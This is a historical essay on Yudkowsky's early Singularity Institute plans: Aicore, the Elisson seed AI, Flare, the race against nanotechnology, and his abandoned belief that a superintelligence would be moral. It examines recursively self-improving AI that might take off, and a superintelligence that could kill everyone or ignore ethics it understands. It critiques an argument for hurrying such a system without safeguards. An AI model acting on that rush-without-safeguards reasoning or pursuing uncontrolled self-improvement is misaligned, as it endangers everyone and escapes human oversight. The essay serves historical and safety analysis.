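The central technology was Aicore, a general framework for programs that reason. A programmer would extend it with "domdules", short for domain modules, each giving the AI four abilities in one subject. In the Plan's example of cash-flow analysis, the AI would first need data structures that represent accounts and payments. It would need small routines to notice simple facts, perhaps that a bill falls due before a customer pays. To understand such a fact, the AI would have to connect the fact to causes and goals, such as the company's need to stay solvent. Finally,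 it would have to invent a payment schedule that met the goal. Aicore would come with modules for goals, causes and similarities, so the programmer would not have to write them. Skills the AI had learned in other subjects, such as looking for anomalies, would carry over to cash flow after a little experience.

The most important module was the one for source code, which Yudkowsky called "the ancestral savannah of computer-based intelligence". He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has to paint a picture one pixel at a time. The module would give the AI a "codic cortex", which would process code as the human visual cortex processes images. Human programmers could use the module for debugging, and an AI would need it to work on itself.

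Yudkowsky expected the first version, Aicore One, to be rigid. People would write its routines and decide what each one meant, and it could improve some of its heuristics, as Eurisko had, but not its architecture. Later versions would remove these limits, and by Aicore Three the modules would learn to connect with one another without human help. Yudkowsky wanted that version to have a fairly complete goal system and almost all the precautions he would want in a real AI, because he thought there was some chance that it would take off.

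The self-optimizing compiler came before Aicore Three. Yudkowsky credited the idea to a fellow Singularitarian, Dan Clemmensen. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Once the AI understood programs well enough, it could translate any programming language into a common format and from there into fast machine code. It could also turn machine code back into readable source. It could then read and optimise every part of its own program, including the code that did the optimising. Yudkowsky did not think this would be enough, because he expected it to produce a superbly efficient version of the existing design, not a new design with "an interesting new purpose".

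Yudkowsky had described the seed AI, which he called Elisson, in "Coding a Transhuman AI". Its builders would explain every level of the design to it, from the code to the reasoning behind the architecture, and would give it the goal of thinking better. If Elisson began to show flashes of real intelligence but ran short of computing power, the institute would quietly spend "a couple of million bucks" to rent the best hardware available for a few days. If that failed, the institute would continue its research until a much better supercomputer appeared. Yudkowsky had originally intended to run this "Last Program" on computers across the internet, but he gave up the idea because such a public project might provoke protest or regulation. He also suggested keeping a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement for the AI to use.

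The early steps in this sequence are recognisable software projects, with features, users and rough schedules. Yudkowsky wrote of Elisson, the decisive step, that "We will add the spark of creativity", but the Plan does not explain how.

### From an AI industry to a private team

When he wrote the Plan, Yudkowsky believed that a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget, so he wanted to spread the work across the software business. Aicore would be open source, meaning anyone could use it for free, read its code and contribute changes. His example was Linux, an operating system that volunteers had built this way. The institute and its volunteers would write the core, and companies would write modules for their own purposes, much as a few people had designed the web's formats and millions of others had filled it with pages.

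To give companies a reason to join in, Yudkowsky wanted to offer them "mundane AI" that made software cheaper to write and maintain. He did not want to offer artificial experts, a promise AI firms had made before and one he called a "shiny sparkly minefield". He estimated that information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would attract an industry. The companies would pay for most of the work on understanding code, and the institute could then use the results to build Elisson. The institute would start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. If hostile laws got in the way, the open-source project could move to Australia or China, or go underground with anonymous contributors.

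This strategy lasted eight months. Yudkowsky released a new version of his design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a", on 18 May 2000, in time for a Foresight Institute gathering. According to Timelines, he marked large parts of the Plan obsolete on 1 September, five weeks after the institute's incorporation. His reasons were the founding and "fundamental shifts in AI strategy" that followed from the new document.

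According to a notice at the top of the surviving copy of the Plan, a private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages, the institute did not currently plan to develop it as open source, and an AI industry might be unnecessary. Yudkowsky explained that he understood seed AI better than before and might be able to build it with fewer resources. If the problem turned out to be harder than he hoped, the old strategy would be the fallback. He last edited this copy in April 2001, so the wording may be later than September 2000.

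Both explanations concern strategy and resources, and neither involves any danger in releasing the code. The switch reflected confidence in a design on paper rather than an early concern for safety, and nobody had built or tested any part of the system in the meantime. The switch also removed a useful check, because under the old strategy programmers outside the movement would have tried Aicore within a few years and found out whether its modules worked together. A private team could go much longer without learning that the theory was wrong.

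### Flare

The programming language Flare was the only part of the Plan that the institute tried to carry out as an open-source project. Yudkowsky had wanted to begin with it because it was easier to build than an AI and much easier to explain. He thought success would bring the institute experience, contacts and credibility. In January 2000 he had more than half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he accused himself of "aggravated vaporware" for discussing it in public.

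Flare programs, the data they worked on and, ideally, their state while running would all take the form of XML, a standard format that stores information as a tree of labelled parts. The institute called the language "annotative" because a person or another program could attach a note to any part of the tree without disturbing the rest. In Lisp, the traditional language of AI research, programs are lists, and an item's meaning often depends on its position, so adding an item can change the meaning of those after it.

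The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) explained what this would do for a self-improving AI. The AI could choose a function labelled as changing nothing outside itself, read the notes on what it did, rewrite it and run the new version. If the new code did change anything outside itself, Flare would report an error. If not, the AI could measure the code's performance against a test stored with the function. A young AI could experiment on its own code this way before it was clever enough to decipher machine instructions. The same document estimated that at least nine-tenths of self-improving AI, and perhaps 97 per cent, was cognitive science and had very little to do with programming languages.

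Yudkowsky (2001), in *PROJ*, told the Extropians on 16 July that the institute still had no funding for Flare, but that a programmer in Atlanta might lead the project as a part-time volunteer. SourceForge's *Flare Programming Language* (2001), the project's page on the open-source hosting site, gives a registration date of 20 July. Four days later, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Fwd*, announced the formal launch and the board's choice of Dmitriy Myshkin as leader. In a project overview, the Singularity Institute (2001) said that Myshkin answered only to the board, so Yudkowsky had no authority over him. The team hoped to write its first line of code in late August.

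Conley (2001), in *Representing code as XML*, asked an online Lisp group in August whether Flare would make AI easier. Most replies were scornful, but one, from Kaz Kylheku, contained a serious technical argument. Flare's users would write in FlareSpeak, a more readable notation resembling Python, and the system would convert it to XML. Kylheku objected that a program that analyzed other programs would have to work on the XML tree, which looked nothing like the code its author had written. In Lisp, the written code and the tree match almost exactly, so writing code that changes code feels natural.

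Yudkowsky had already defended XML against a similar complaint in July. He wrote that the institute wanted the tree structure, with its room for notes, and that the angle brackets mattered only when someone saved or inspected a program. This is a fair answer for an AI, which could read the tree directly, but it does not help the human programmers Kylheku had in mind, who would have had to write the first self-modifying programs.

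The Flare Project's home page listed five people: Myshkin, Yudkowsky, Mike Li, Michael Baj and Richard Walker. They published an overview, a statement of goals, a guide to FlareSpeak and several descriptions of proposed features. There is no sign that they ever released a working version of the language. Timelines dates the official cancellation to 2003, but its source is a wiki page from 2007.

As far as the surviving evidence shows, the institute never wrote any part of a seed AI or a version of Aicore, and Flare remained a set of specifications. The Flare overview of 2001 treated the first code for the AI project as still to come, and Yudkowsky later stopped preparing to write it because he had come to see the AI's goals as the more urgent problem. The institute did support AI programming in 2008, when it helped to found OpenCog, an open-source project under Ben Goertzel. Goertzel's company,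 Novamente, donated much of the code.

### Designed minds and trained ones

Yudkowsky's last large design paper was *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which he released as a draft in April 2002. It appeared in 2007 as a chapter of more than a hundred pages in a book edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Yudkowsky argued that intelligence is a "supersystem" of many specialised parts that depend on one another, with no single essence. He arranged these parts in five levels: code, sensory modalities (such as vision), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope of finding one simple principle from which all the rest would follow.

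Neural networks were one of Yudkowsky's examples. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Its builders show it examples instead of writing rules for it, and use a standard procedure to adjust the connections a little at a time until its answers improve. Yudkowsky granted that such networks could learn a wide range of tasks if small adjustments led steadily towards a solution and the computer was fast enough. He called them "generically intelligent" but not generally intelligent, and thought they might help with the early stages of a larger design.

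This method produced the AI systems that later learned to converse, write software and solve hard mathematical problems. Their builders trained very large networks on huge amounts of text and other data, without writing modules for causes, concepts or goals. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had denied that a mind was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". That was wrong as a forecast of how people would build capable AI. His description of intelligence as a system of many specialised parts may still be right, because training can produce complicated internal machinery that no designer planned. He was right that source code would suit AI well, since programming became one of the things trained networks do best.

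The difference matters most for self-improvement. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that read and edited its own source code, guided by notes explaining the purpose of each part. The code that runs a neural network is fairly short, and nearly all of the network's ability lies in billions of numbers that have no such notes. Neither its builders nor the network itself can read these numbers as they would read a program. A neural network can still help make a better one by improving the training methods and running experiments, but someone then has to train the successor, which takes a great deal of computing. The available hardware therefore affects this kind of self-improvement from the start, whereas Yudkowsky had treated hardware as roughly fixed during the first stage of takeoff.

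## The argument that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology

In the Plan, Yudkowsky developed the argument for speed that he also made under the principle of Solidarity. He called AI the best candidate for creating the Singularity and nanotechnology the most likely cause of human extinction. He concluded that "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology".

He argued that nanotechnology would arrive soon and lead to nanowar, which could end humanity, and that nobody could safely ban the technology. In his view, a superintelligence could prevent the catastrophe, and AI was easier to hasten than the other ways of creating one, such as uploading a human mind or enhancing a brain. He concluded that people who wanted humanity to survive should build an AI as fast as they could. The conclusion depends on all of these premises, and the first has held up worst.

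### Grey goo and nanowar

Grey goo would be an accident, whereas in a nanowar people would use nanotechnology to kill on purpose. Yudkowsky did not always distinguish the two. In January 1999 he expected researchers at the Foresight Institute or Zyvex, a Texas company, to publish too much, after which "someone will reduce the Earth to grey goo". Zyvex was trying to make an assembler, a machine that would build products molecule by molecule. By August he wrote in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that he was worried about deliberately developed weapons and not about goo. In the Plan he called nanowar "far more likely, and far more deadly".

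Yudkowsky feared war more than accidents because engineers can study a malfunctioning machine and build a defence against it, but the makers of a weapon will study any defence and look for a way past it. In the August message he estimated that military goo would follow the invention of nanotechnology within three months, spaceships within six months, shields against grey goo within a year, a working lunar colony within two years and uploading within four. He expected that there would never be shields against military goo.

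Nanotechnology could also make older weapons easier to build. In another exchange that January, Yudkowsky suggested that it might produce fusion bombs that needed little uranium. Billy Brown, who had earlier urged him to build a non-sentient AI, wondered why everyone was focusing on nanobots when cheap robots of many sizes were available.

Yudkowsky's account of how the war would start lacked detail. If Zyvex succeeded, he thought, the American government would confiscate the technology, unless the company could hide it until it was able to fight the government and win. The government might then conquer the world or keep the technology secret, or the secret might get out and provoke a nuclear strike. He was confident that the process would end in dictatorship or nanowar, the only two outcomes he could see. But in the Plan he admitted that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent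 into chaos", and that he could find no explanation of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long the software for each would take.

### Why deterrence would fail

Nuclear deterrence works because a state considering an attack expects enough of its target's weapons to survive for a devastating reply. Yudkowsky believed that this depended on limits of nuclear weapons that nanoweapons lacked. In January 1999 he described four differences to Brown. Nanotechnology would be far more destructive, and a country could develop it with less visible preparation, giving its rivals less warning. It would also offer a better chance of disarming an enemy with the first blow, and bring greater benefits to a country that used it. A nuclear power that saw a rival getting close to nanotechnology might decide to strike while it still could.

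In August 1997, two years before the Plan, Yudkowsky argued that the danger of nanotechnology depended on how many powers had it. Nick Bostrom had argued on the Extropians list that the first country with nanotechnology might take over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that such a country could subdue its enemies within days, but noted that the United States had once had a similar chance with nuclear weapons and had not taken it. If only three or four powers had nanotechnology, he thought the world might be about as stable as it already was, depending on how well a first strike would work. But nanotechnology copies itself, so everyone could have it. With more than a hundred owners, it would be as if every country had a nuclear arsenal, which he considered fatal.

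In the Plan he cited several works that had convinced him, including *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but that factories that could copy themselves would make a confrontation between equals unstable, because each side would feel pressure to start a military build-up before the other. For example, if such factories doubled their output every week, a country that began four weeks late would face a rival with sixteen times its capacity.

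Gubrud's paper supports the Plan's fear of war much better than its deadline or its remedy. He wrote that nobody was in a race to build assemblers, because "no one is even close". A serious effort would cost billions of dollars, and he thought it foolish to expect a small team to succeed in the near term, which weakens the idea that Zyvex might suddenly do it. He also thought nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was highly refined. He proposed arms control, inspection and collective security, though he conceded that these would take unprecedented cooperation. He listed advanced AI beside nanotechnology as a cause of the same instability, rather than as a remedy, because it too could automate the production of weapons.

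Yudkowsky had no faith in diplomacy, and in March 2000 he wished other Extropians luck in preventing a nanowar but told them that "in the long run, the task is hopeless" (Yudkowsky 2000). A member who signed himself Robert replied with a way to avoid one of the likelier wars. People with nanotechnology could build a second Taiwan, move everyone there and give the old island to China. The proposal doesn't account for why people fight over particular places, but it raises a fair question about whether great abundance would remove some motives for war. Gubrud expected abundance to create new motives, because countries would be able to exploit the oceans, Antarctica and space, and would quarrel over who owned them.

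### Why AI could win the race

Yudkowsky compared technologies by their "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) dates, which are when each would arrive if progress continued at its present pace, with no extra effort and no help from the others. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. AI was therefore ten years behind nanotechnology and uploading thirty, and the question was which of the two could catch up with more money and effort.

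He thought AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate, because programmers need only computers. It would also survive a ban better, since people could at least try to run an AI on home computers linked by encrypted connections. Brain enhancement requires a hospital, surgeons and imaging equipment, and the most thorough kind would begin with children, who would have to grow up before they could contribute. Uploading without nanotechnology requires a laboratory too large to hide.

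An Extropian called den Otter objected that nanotechnology would itself make uploading possible. If assemblers arrived around 2015, people could upload themselves by 2020 or so and would never have to trust an AI. Yudkowsky agreed that uploading would follow within about four years of nanotechnology, but he expected the weapons within three months. Den Otter also thought a superintelligence would be a far more dangerous weapon than any nanotech goo, because it could invent new ways to kill. Yudkowsky replied that there was little difference between vaporising the Earth and toasting it to charcoal, and that an AI, unlike nanotechnology, could have a conscience. The rest of his argument depends on his reasons for expecting that conscience to be a good one.

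In the same message he briefly wondered whether he was being as naive about the abuse of AI as he accused Zyvex of being about weapons, and whether any technology able to save the world could blow it up two years earlier. He answered that he expected AI to advance so suddenly that nobody would have time to misuse it.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, gave a better argument about the order of the two technologies. He still believed that AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but called this "logically beside the point". He argued that the order should depend on how much success with one would reduce the danger from the other. A benevolent AI could work on defences against nanotechnology and refuse to develop weapons, and a powerful enough one could prevent a war. Safe nanotechnology would do little to make AI safe, and would even increase the danger by leading to computers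 so fast that people could create an AI by brute force without understanding what they were doing.

Bostrom made much the same case in 2002, in a passage that the satirical Effective Altruism Forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes at length. He wrote that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually anyway, and that getting it early would shorten the period between dangerous replicators and adequate defences. This argument holds even if nanotechnology is far off, but it only supports developing AI first. If nanotechnology is fifty years away, AI could take forty years and still come first, so the case for speed also depends on nanotechnology arriving soon.

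### The Plan's decision example

Yudkowsky called the skill of choosing between futures "navigation". For each possible action, a navigator estimates the probability of each future, multiplies it by that future's value, and adds up the results. In the Plan's example, action A1 has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 per cent chance of leading to a Singularity. For action A2, the chances are 20 per cent and 45 per cent.

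Yudkowsky gave no values for these futures. Suppose that a Singularity is worth 1, that nanowar is worth −*d*, where *d* measures how bad it is, and that anything else is worth 0. Then:

- A1 is worth 0.50 − 0.30*d*.
- A2 is worth 0.45 − 0.20*d*.

A2 is better when 0.45 − 0.20*d* is greater than 0.50 − 0.30*d*, that is, when *d* exceeds 0.5. If nanowar is exactly as bad as a Singularity is good, *d* is 1, so A1 is worth 0.20 and A2 is worth 0.25. A2, the cautious action, is then better even though it makes a Singularity less likely, and someone who pursued only the highest chance of a Singularity would wrongly choose A1.

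In the example, every Singularity is good. Suppose instead that a Singularity goes well with probability *q* and otherwise kills everyone, which is as bad as nanowar. Its average value is then *q* − (1 − *q*)*d*. If *d* is 1 and *q* is 0.4, the average value is −0.2, so a Singularity is on average worse than nothing happening.

Whether haste still makes sense depends on which futures the extra Singularities replace. If they replace nanowars, haste helps even when *q* is small, because a poor chance of survival is better than none. If they replace futures in which humanity carries on peacefully without a superintelligence, haste does harm whenever *q* is less than *d*/(1 + *d*), or one half when *d* is 1. Yudkowsky gave the peaceful futures little chance. He wrote in the Plan that the future, without intervention, "ends with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons", and he inferred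 that humanity could not be picky about what kind of Singularity it got, which follows if his forecast is right.

A year later, in January 2001, Yudkowsky no longer treated every Singularity as a success. He told another Extropian, John Marlow, that humanity's chance of survival was the product of three probabilities: that AI comes before nanotechnology, that Friendly AI is possible, and that the first group to create AI gets the friendliness right. Rushing raises the first probability but may lower the third. To take invented figures, if rushing raised the first from 0.5 to 0.7 but lowered the third from 0.5 to 0.3, their product would fall from 0.25 to 0.21, and extinction would become more likely. The Plan's example does not allow for this possibility.

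The satirical post criticizes this style of reasoning for a different reason. Its author argues that if success would save 10⁵² future lives, even a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of success is worth a trillion lives, and therefore asks donors for money to build a friendly AI. The satire works against arguments that rely on an enormous stake to make up for a negligible probability. Yudkowsky thought nanowar was likely, so his argument in the Plan was not of that kind. He also advised against using navigation at all when small changes in the assumptions would change the answer. The weakness in his argument was that he had little evidence for the high probability he gave to nanowar.

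### If nanotechnology came first

According to the table of contents Yudkowsky posted when he announced the Plan, its longest section dealt with what to do if the institute lost the race. He defined failure as an event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, and treated billions of deaths as at least a partial failure. He expected any survivors to create a Singularity eventually.

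Yudkowsky therefore wanted survival stations, most likely in space. They would have to sustain life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a viable culture, be out of the line of fire and exist before military nanotechnology did. The institute could begin by paying for a paper on what a station would require, perhaps with advice from the Molecular Manufacturing Shortcut Group, which studied nanotechnology and space travel. By Yudkowsky's timetable, however, the first spaceships built with nanotechnology would appear three months after the weapons, and a lunar colony 21 months after them. Designing the stations in advance could shorten the delay, but no one could launch them before the tools to build them existed.

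Yudkowsky thought the most effective fallback was a "brute-force" seed AI, which programmers would design in advance and run once nanotechnology supplied fast enough computers. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching far more possibilities. His model was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He believed that it examined two billion moves a second (the usual figure is 200 million positions) to Kasparov's two, and joked that it was about a billionth as smart. In March 2000 he told the Extropians that he would need at least 10¹⁷ operations a second and would probably want 10²¹, enough for a hundred times human capacity at a hundred times human speed. With 10²⁴ he could evolve a population of AIs. He asked them to delay nanowar for a couple of years after the invention of such computers, make the computers as fast as possible,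 and ensure that he, Lenat and two other researchers got some.

This fallback is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2001, when he warned Marlow that anyone with such a computer could create an AI without knowledge or wisdom. In the Plan, he had proposed doing something close to that himself.

If nobody had a seed AI ready, the institute could try "emergency neurotranscendence". Doctors would attach tiny devices to a volunteer's neurons in the hope of producing a mind clever enough to write the AI or rescue humanity some other way. Yudkowsky saw that machines able to work safely inside a brain are much harder to build than weapons that work in the open air. The doctors would therefore need designs made in advance, the goodwill of whoever controlled the technology, or a willingness to take safety risks.

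Yudkowsky also considered training people to notice their own rationalisations on a brain scanner, so that a desperate government might trust them with nanotechnology, but he thought this a fringe possibility. If the prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war, he expected Australia to have a good chance of surviving and civilisation to lose ten to fifty years. He suggested an "Australian Backup Initiative" to preserve what people had learned about AI in case this happened. Brown had argued that a nuclear war would only delay the Singularity, but Yudkowsky was not sure that humanity would do better the second time, and asked everyone "not to deliberately start a nuclear war".

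### Nonsuppression and Joy's proposal

The principle of Nonsuppression ruled out obstructing nanotechnology, even for someone who expected it to destroy the world. Den Otter thought the race was too important for good sportsmanship. Yudkowsky answered in August 1999 that sportsmanship was part of how people would survive it. He argued that attacking the leading nanotechnologists would alienate everyone who might help him, remove the people most alert to the danger and invite attacks on AI researchers in return. He also thought he could discourage only the people who listened to him, whom he called "probably the best of all evils", and that others would then build the technology instead.

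The same rule protected AI projects. In September 2000 Eugene Leitl, another Extropian, said that he would use nuclear weapons to destroy individual research facilities that posed a convincing threat to humanity. In *Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked whether Leitl was so sure that he knew better than the people who had understood enough to build an AI. Yudkowsky added the same day that he was not enthusiastic about trusting their competence, but that any system of coercion would make things worse. Leitl replied that his mistake would kill some researchers, while theirs could kill everyone on planets across millions of light years. Yudkowsky answered that if Leitl destroyed a sound AI project by mistake, grey goo would wipe out the Earth, an argument that made the nanotechnology deadline a reason not to stop even a doubtful AI project.

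Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, shared many of the same fears but reached the opposite conclusion. His article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in Wired in April 2000. Joy was disturbed by a passage about a world in which machines do everything better than people and humanity is at their mercy. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because a small group might need only knowledge to misuse them, not the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that humanity should give up the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

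In *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000), written for the Molecular Manufacturing Shortcut Group, Tihamer Toth-Fejel was more cheerful, predicting that humanity would most likely "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes".

Yudkowsky answered Joy in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He objected to the word "we", which assumed a unity that humanity did not have. If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he argued, "we" could more easily decide to end world hunger. He thought that, at most, the United States and many other countries would ban AI development. Computers would keep getting faster, and AI would come within reach of the countries without a ban, then of small factions, then of a lone hacker in a basement.

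Past attempts at relinquishment partly support both men. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and most of the world followed in a treaty three years later. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly ran a very large weapons programme for years afterwards. Yudkowsky's argument also fits AI better than nanotechnology. Faster computers reduce the skill needed to build an AI, but no comparable trend was making assemblers easier for a hacker to build. If Gubrud was right about the cost, assemblers would have required large projects that inspectors could look for. Nanotechnology, the danger that motivated the Plan, may therefore have been easier to restrain than AI, the Plan's proposed remedy.

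### What became of molecular manufacturing

The founders' fear depended on assemblers being possible. The best-known challenge to that assumption came from Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he argued that a machine placing atoms one at a time would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

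Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in position and bring them together, and he noted that living cells already contain molecular machines that build things. When the two men debated the matter in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley argued that the machinery of cells works in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals, and that pushing two molecules together does not generally produce the desired reaction. Drexler had no working device to support his case. In 2006, an expert committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and recommended experiments.

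Drexler had meanwhile played down grey goo. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory need not contain any machine that could copy itself on its own. The factory could stay in one place, depend on special supplies and be no more able to spread out of control than other factory equipment. They wanted governments to prohibit free-living replicators, which they said would be hard to build and of little use. They thought weapons were the greater problem, because weapons would be easier to make and more attractive to investors. Yudkowsky had also ranked weapons above grey goo, but Phoenix and Drexler pointed to arms control as the response.

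By late 2026 nobody had built an assembler. Zyvex's successor, Zyvex Labs, sells a machine that removes hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface to draw patterns less than a nanometre wide. The machine does control atoms, but it works slowly on a small area and cannot build another machine. Chemists have made molecules with moving parts. Biologists can fold DNA into chosen shapes and design new proteins, which Drexler suggested as a first step in 1981. None of this is close to a general-purpose factory, and most of what companies now sell as nanotechnology consists of fine particles, coatings and electronics.

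Yudkowsky was right that AI would be easier to hasten than uploading. Large investments produced very capable AI systems, but by 2024 brain mapping had got only as far as the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. However, the deadline meant to justify the hurry passed without an assembler or a nanowar. His claims that such a war would follow the invention of assemblers, and that no treaty could prevent it, remain untested.

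The failed forecast changes the conclusion of the decision example. Because nanowar is no longer close, faster work on AI mostly replaces futures in which humanity would have survived anyway, and those are the futures where haste can do harm. If extinction is nine times as bad as a good Singularity is good, replacing such a future is worthwhile only if the chance of a good outcome is above 90 per cent.

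## The belief that a superintelligence would be moral

Hurrying to build a superintelligence makes sense only if it would probably treat people well. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky expected that it would, because he believed that a mind far more intelligent than any human would discover what was right and then do it. If he was right, its builders did not need to choose its goals, and a hurried team would do as well as a careful one.

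### The argument of 1997

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, written in September 2008, Yudkowsky reconstructed the argument he had held in 1997, when he was 17 or 18. He did not know whether life had any meaning. If it had none, he reasoned, every outcome had no value and no action was better than another, so he could ignore that possibility when deciding what to do. If life did have a meaning, humans had failed to agree on it and probably needed a superintelligence to find it. When some people objected that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, he thought they must mean either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was right, in which case building the machine could not be wrong.

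Yudkowsky warned that he did not trust his memory and found his old writings too painful to reread. A message from the time confirms most of what he remembered. On 3 December 1998, after another Extropian, Alejandro Dubrovsky, asked for the "tight logic chain" behind his pursuit of the Singularity, Yudkowsky (1998) gave it in three steps:

1. Start with no goals at all.
2. Either at least one goal has a value other than zero, or none has. If none has, that possibility adds nothing to any choice, so act as if some unknown goal has value.
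3. A superintelligence is the best means of finding out which goal that is, and it will try to act on the answer. Creating one is therefore valuable.

The second step uses algebra. Let *p* be the probability that something has value, and let *V* be the value of an action if something does. The action's expected value is *pV* + (1 − *p*) × 0, or *pV*. As long as *p* is above zero, the action with the highest *V* is best, however small *p* is. The algebra is correct given its assumptions, but it does not show which action has the highest *V*. That is left to the third step, which rests on two claims that Yudkowsky called very probable but too complex to justify in the message. In his summary he said only that he didn't see "anything else for a superintelligence to do" but what was right.

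Yudkowsky wanted to start from nothing because he distrusted what evolution had given him. Paul Hughes (1998), in *Singularity of another kind*, quoted him as calling human goals a "legacy system from the days of hunter-gatherer tribes". In his view, a person who put survival first was merely embracing "a set of genetic puppet strings". In January 1999 he told the list that he wanted to justify every assumption with a chain of logic that led back to a blank slate.

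A well-known objection to any such chain, usually credited to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, is that statements about what ought to be done do not follow from statements about what is the case. A chain that starts with no values therefore cannot end with one. Yudkowsky recalled answering in 1997 that, by the same reasoning, a real thing can come only from another real thing, which would prove that nothing exists. He concluded that morality, existence and conscious experience were three linked problems, too hard for humans, and that solving them might take new physics, perhaps even loops in time. He treated the gap in his argument as one more reason to build a superintelligence.

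### Where the argument fails

By 2008 Yudkowsky thought the flaws were too many to count, but he named several. One was treating utility as "a sort of stuff" that outcomes contain, so that a meaningless life contained none. Decision theorists use utility only to record which outcomes someone prefers and by how much. Its zero is as arbitrary as the zero on a thermometer, and the cancellation still works if every outcome is worth 100.

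The mistake therefore does not affect the algebra, but it helped to hide the possibility that people could still rank actions by their own preferences if no goal had objective value. Yudkowsky had assumed that all outcomes would then be equally good, but people would still prefer living to dying. Let *W* be the value of an action by human preferences in a world without objective values. The expected value is then *pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*, and the second term no longer disappears. Suppose *p* is one half, and building the machine gains 1 if objective values exist but loses 10 if they do not, because the machine kills everyone. The expected value of building it is then 0.5 − 5, or −4.5.

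Yudkowsky had a reply of sorts in 1998, when he wrote that if there was no objective morality, he could do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to behave as if there was one. That might settle the question for him, but a superintelligence would also affect nearly six billion other people, who had their own wants.

A more serious flaw is the step from knowing what is right to doing it. Yudkowsky had pictured "should" as a pure force of compulsion, which would bind any mind that worked out what it should do. But a chess program could contain a complete and correct theory of ethics and still choose its moves by their chance of winning, because nothing in the program connects the theory to the choice. He later made this point himself in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, using the example of a machine in which a certain transistor gives +3 volts when the machine accepts an argument. An engineer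 could build an almost identical machine in which the same transistor gives −3 volts then. However good the argument is, some possible mind will reject it, because "compulsion is not a property of arguments". The example shows that such a mind is possible, but not how often real engineers would build one.

Even a machine with the goal of doing right would need some way to recognise what is right. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky recalled that in 1999 he had claimed to know nothing about morality, while trusting a superintelligence to reason its way to the answer. He had avoided asking where the machine would get its method. A programmer can write a search for a large prime number without knowing the number in advance, because there is a known way to test each candidate. Someone who knows nothing about morality has no such test to write, and neither does a machine that person builds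 to design a better machine.

Yudkowsky had also assumed that whatever compels every mind is what people mean by "right". In 2008 he wrote that he had not even thought to state this assumption. He had come close in January 1999, when he defined objective morality as an unknown physical object that roughly matches human goals and "which motivates superintelligences". The same thing need not meet both conditions. Almost any capable machine would have a use for energy, but that does not make it right to take all of it. Kindness matches human goals fairly well, but it might not motivate any machine whose builders left it out. In *Could Anything Be Right?* Yudkowsky asked what would make something a morality if no human could ever see any appeal in it. He compared such a morality to a stone tablet that commands murder and gives no reason.

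### The exchange with Nick Bostrom

Most of these objections could have been made at the time. Nick Bostrom, then in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics, replied to Yudkowsky on 4 December 1998, the day after the three steps appeared. He disputed the assumption that nobody knows anything about objective morality. He wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun, and that they could agree on many other moral truths. If one of those truths was that living people should have the chance to survive the Singularity, he argued, it was no longer clear that causing it was right "no matter what". Bostrom was fairly sure that waiting a year would be right if the delay would greatly increase everyone's chance of survival.

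Yudkowsky replied three hours later that such torture was "with at least 90% probability, not right". He said he did not know that it was wrong, but that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He also denied that the Singularity justified any means, because anyone less than superintelligent still had to respect the rules of social cooperation. But he saw no need to plan for human survival. If preserving people was objectively the moral thing to do, the same reasoning would bind the beings that came after the Singularity. If morality did not bind them, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out whether it did "short of trying it".

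This reply relies heavily on the premise that a superintelligence would be moral. If that is true, precautions are unnecessary when human survival is right and improper when it isn't. Yudkowsky said he did not care morally when the Singularity came, as long as it came within the next thousand years or so. He was in a hurry because he thought humanity would probably destroy itself first, and the nanotechnology deadline made that fear urgent. But the experiment he proposed could not be repeated, and if the superintelligence turned out not to be moral, there might be no survivors to use the result.

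Bostrom then questioned the premise. He was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", and pointed out that some very intelligent humans are very wicked. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad. But the weight it gave them would depend on how moral it was, so its makers should build strong moral drives into it and link those drives to human survival.

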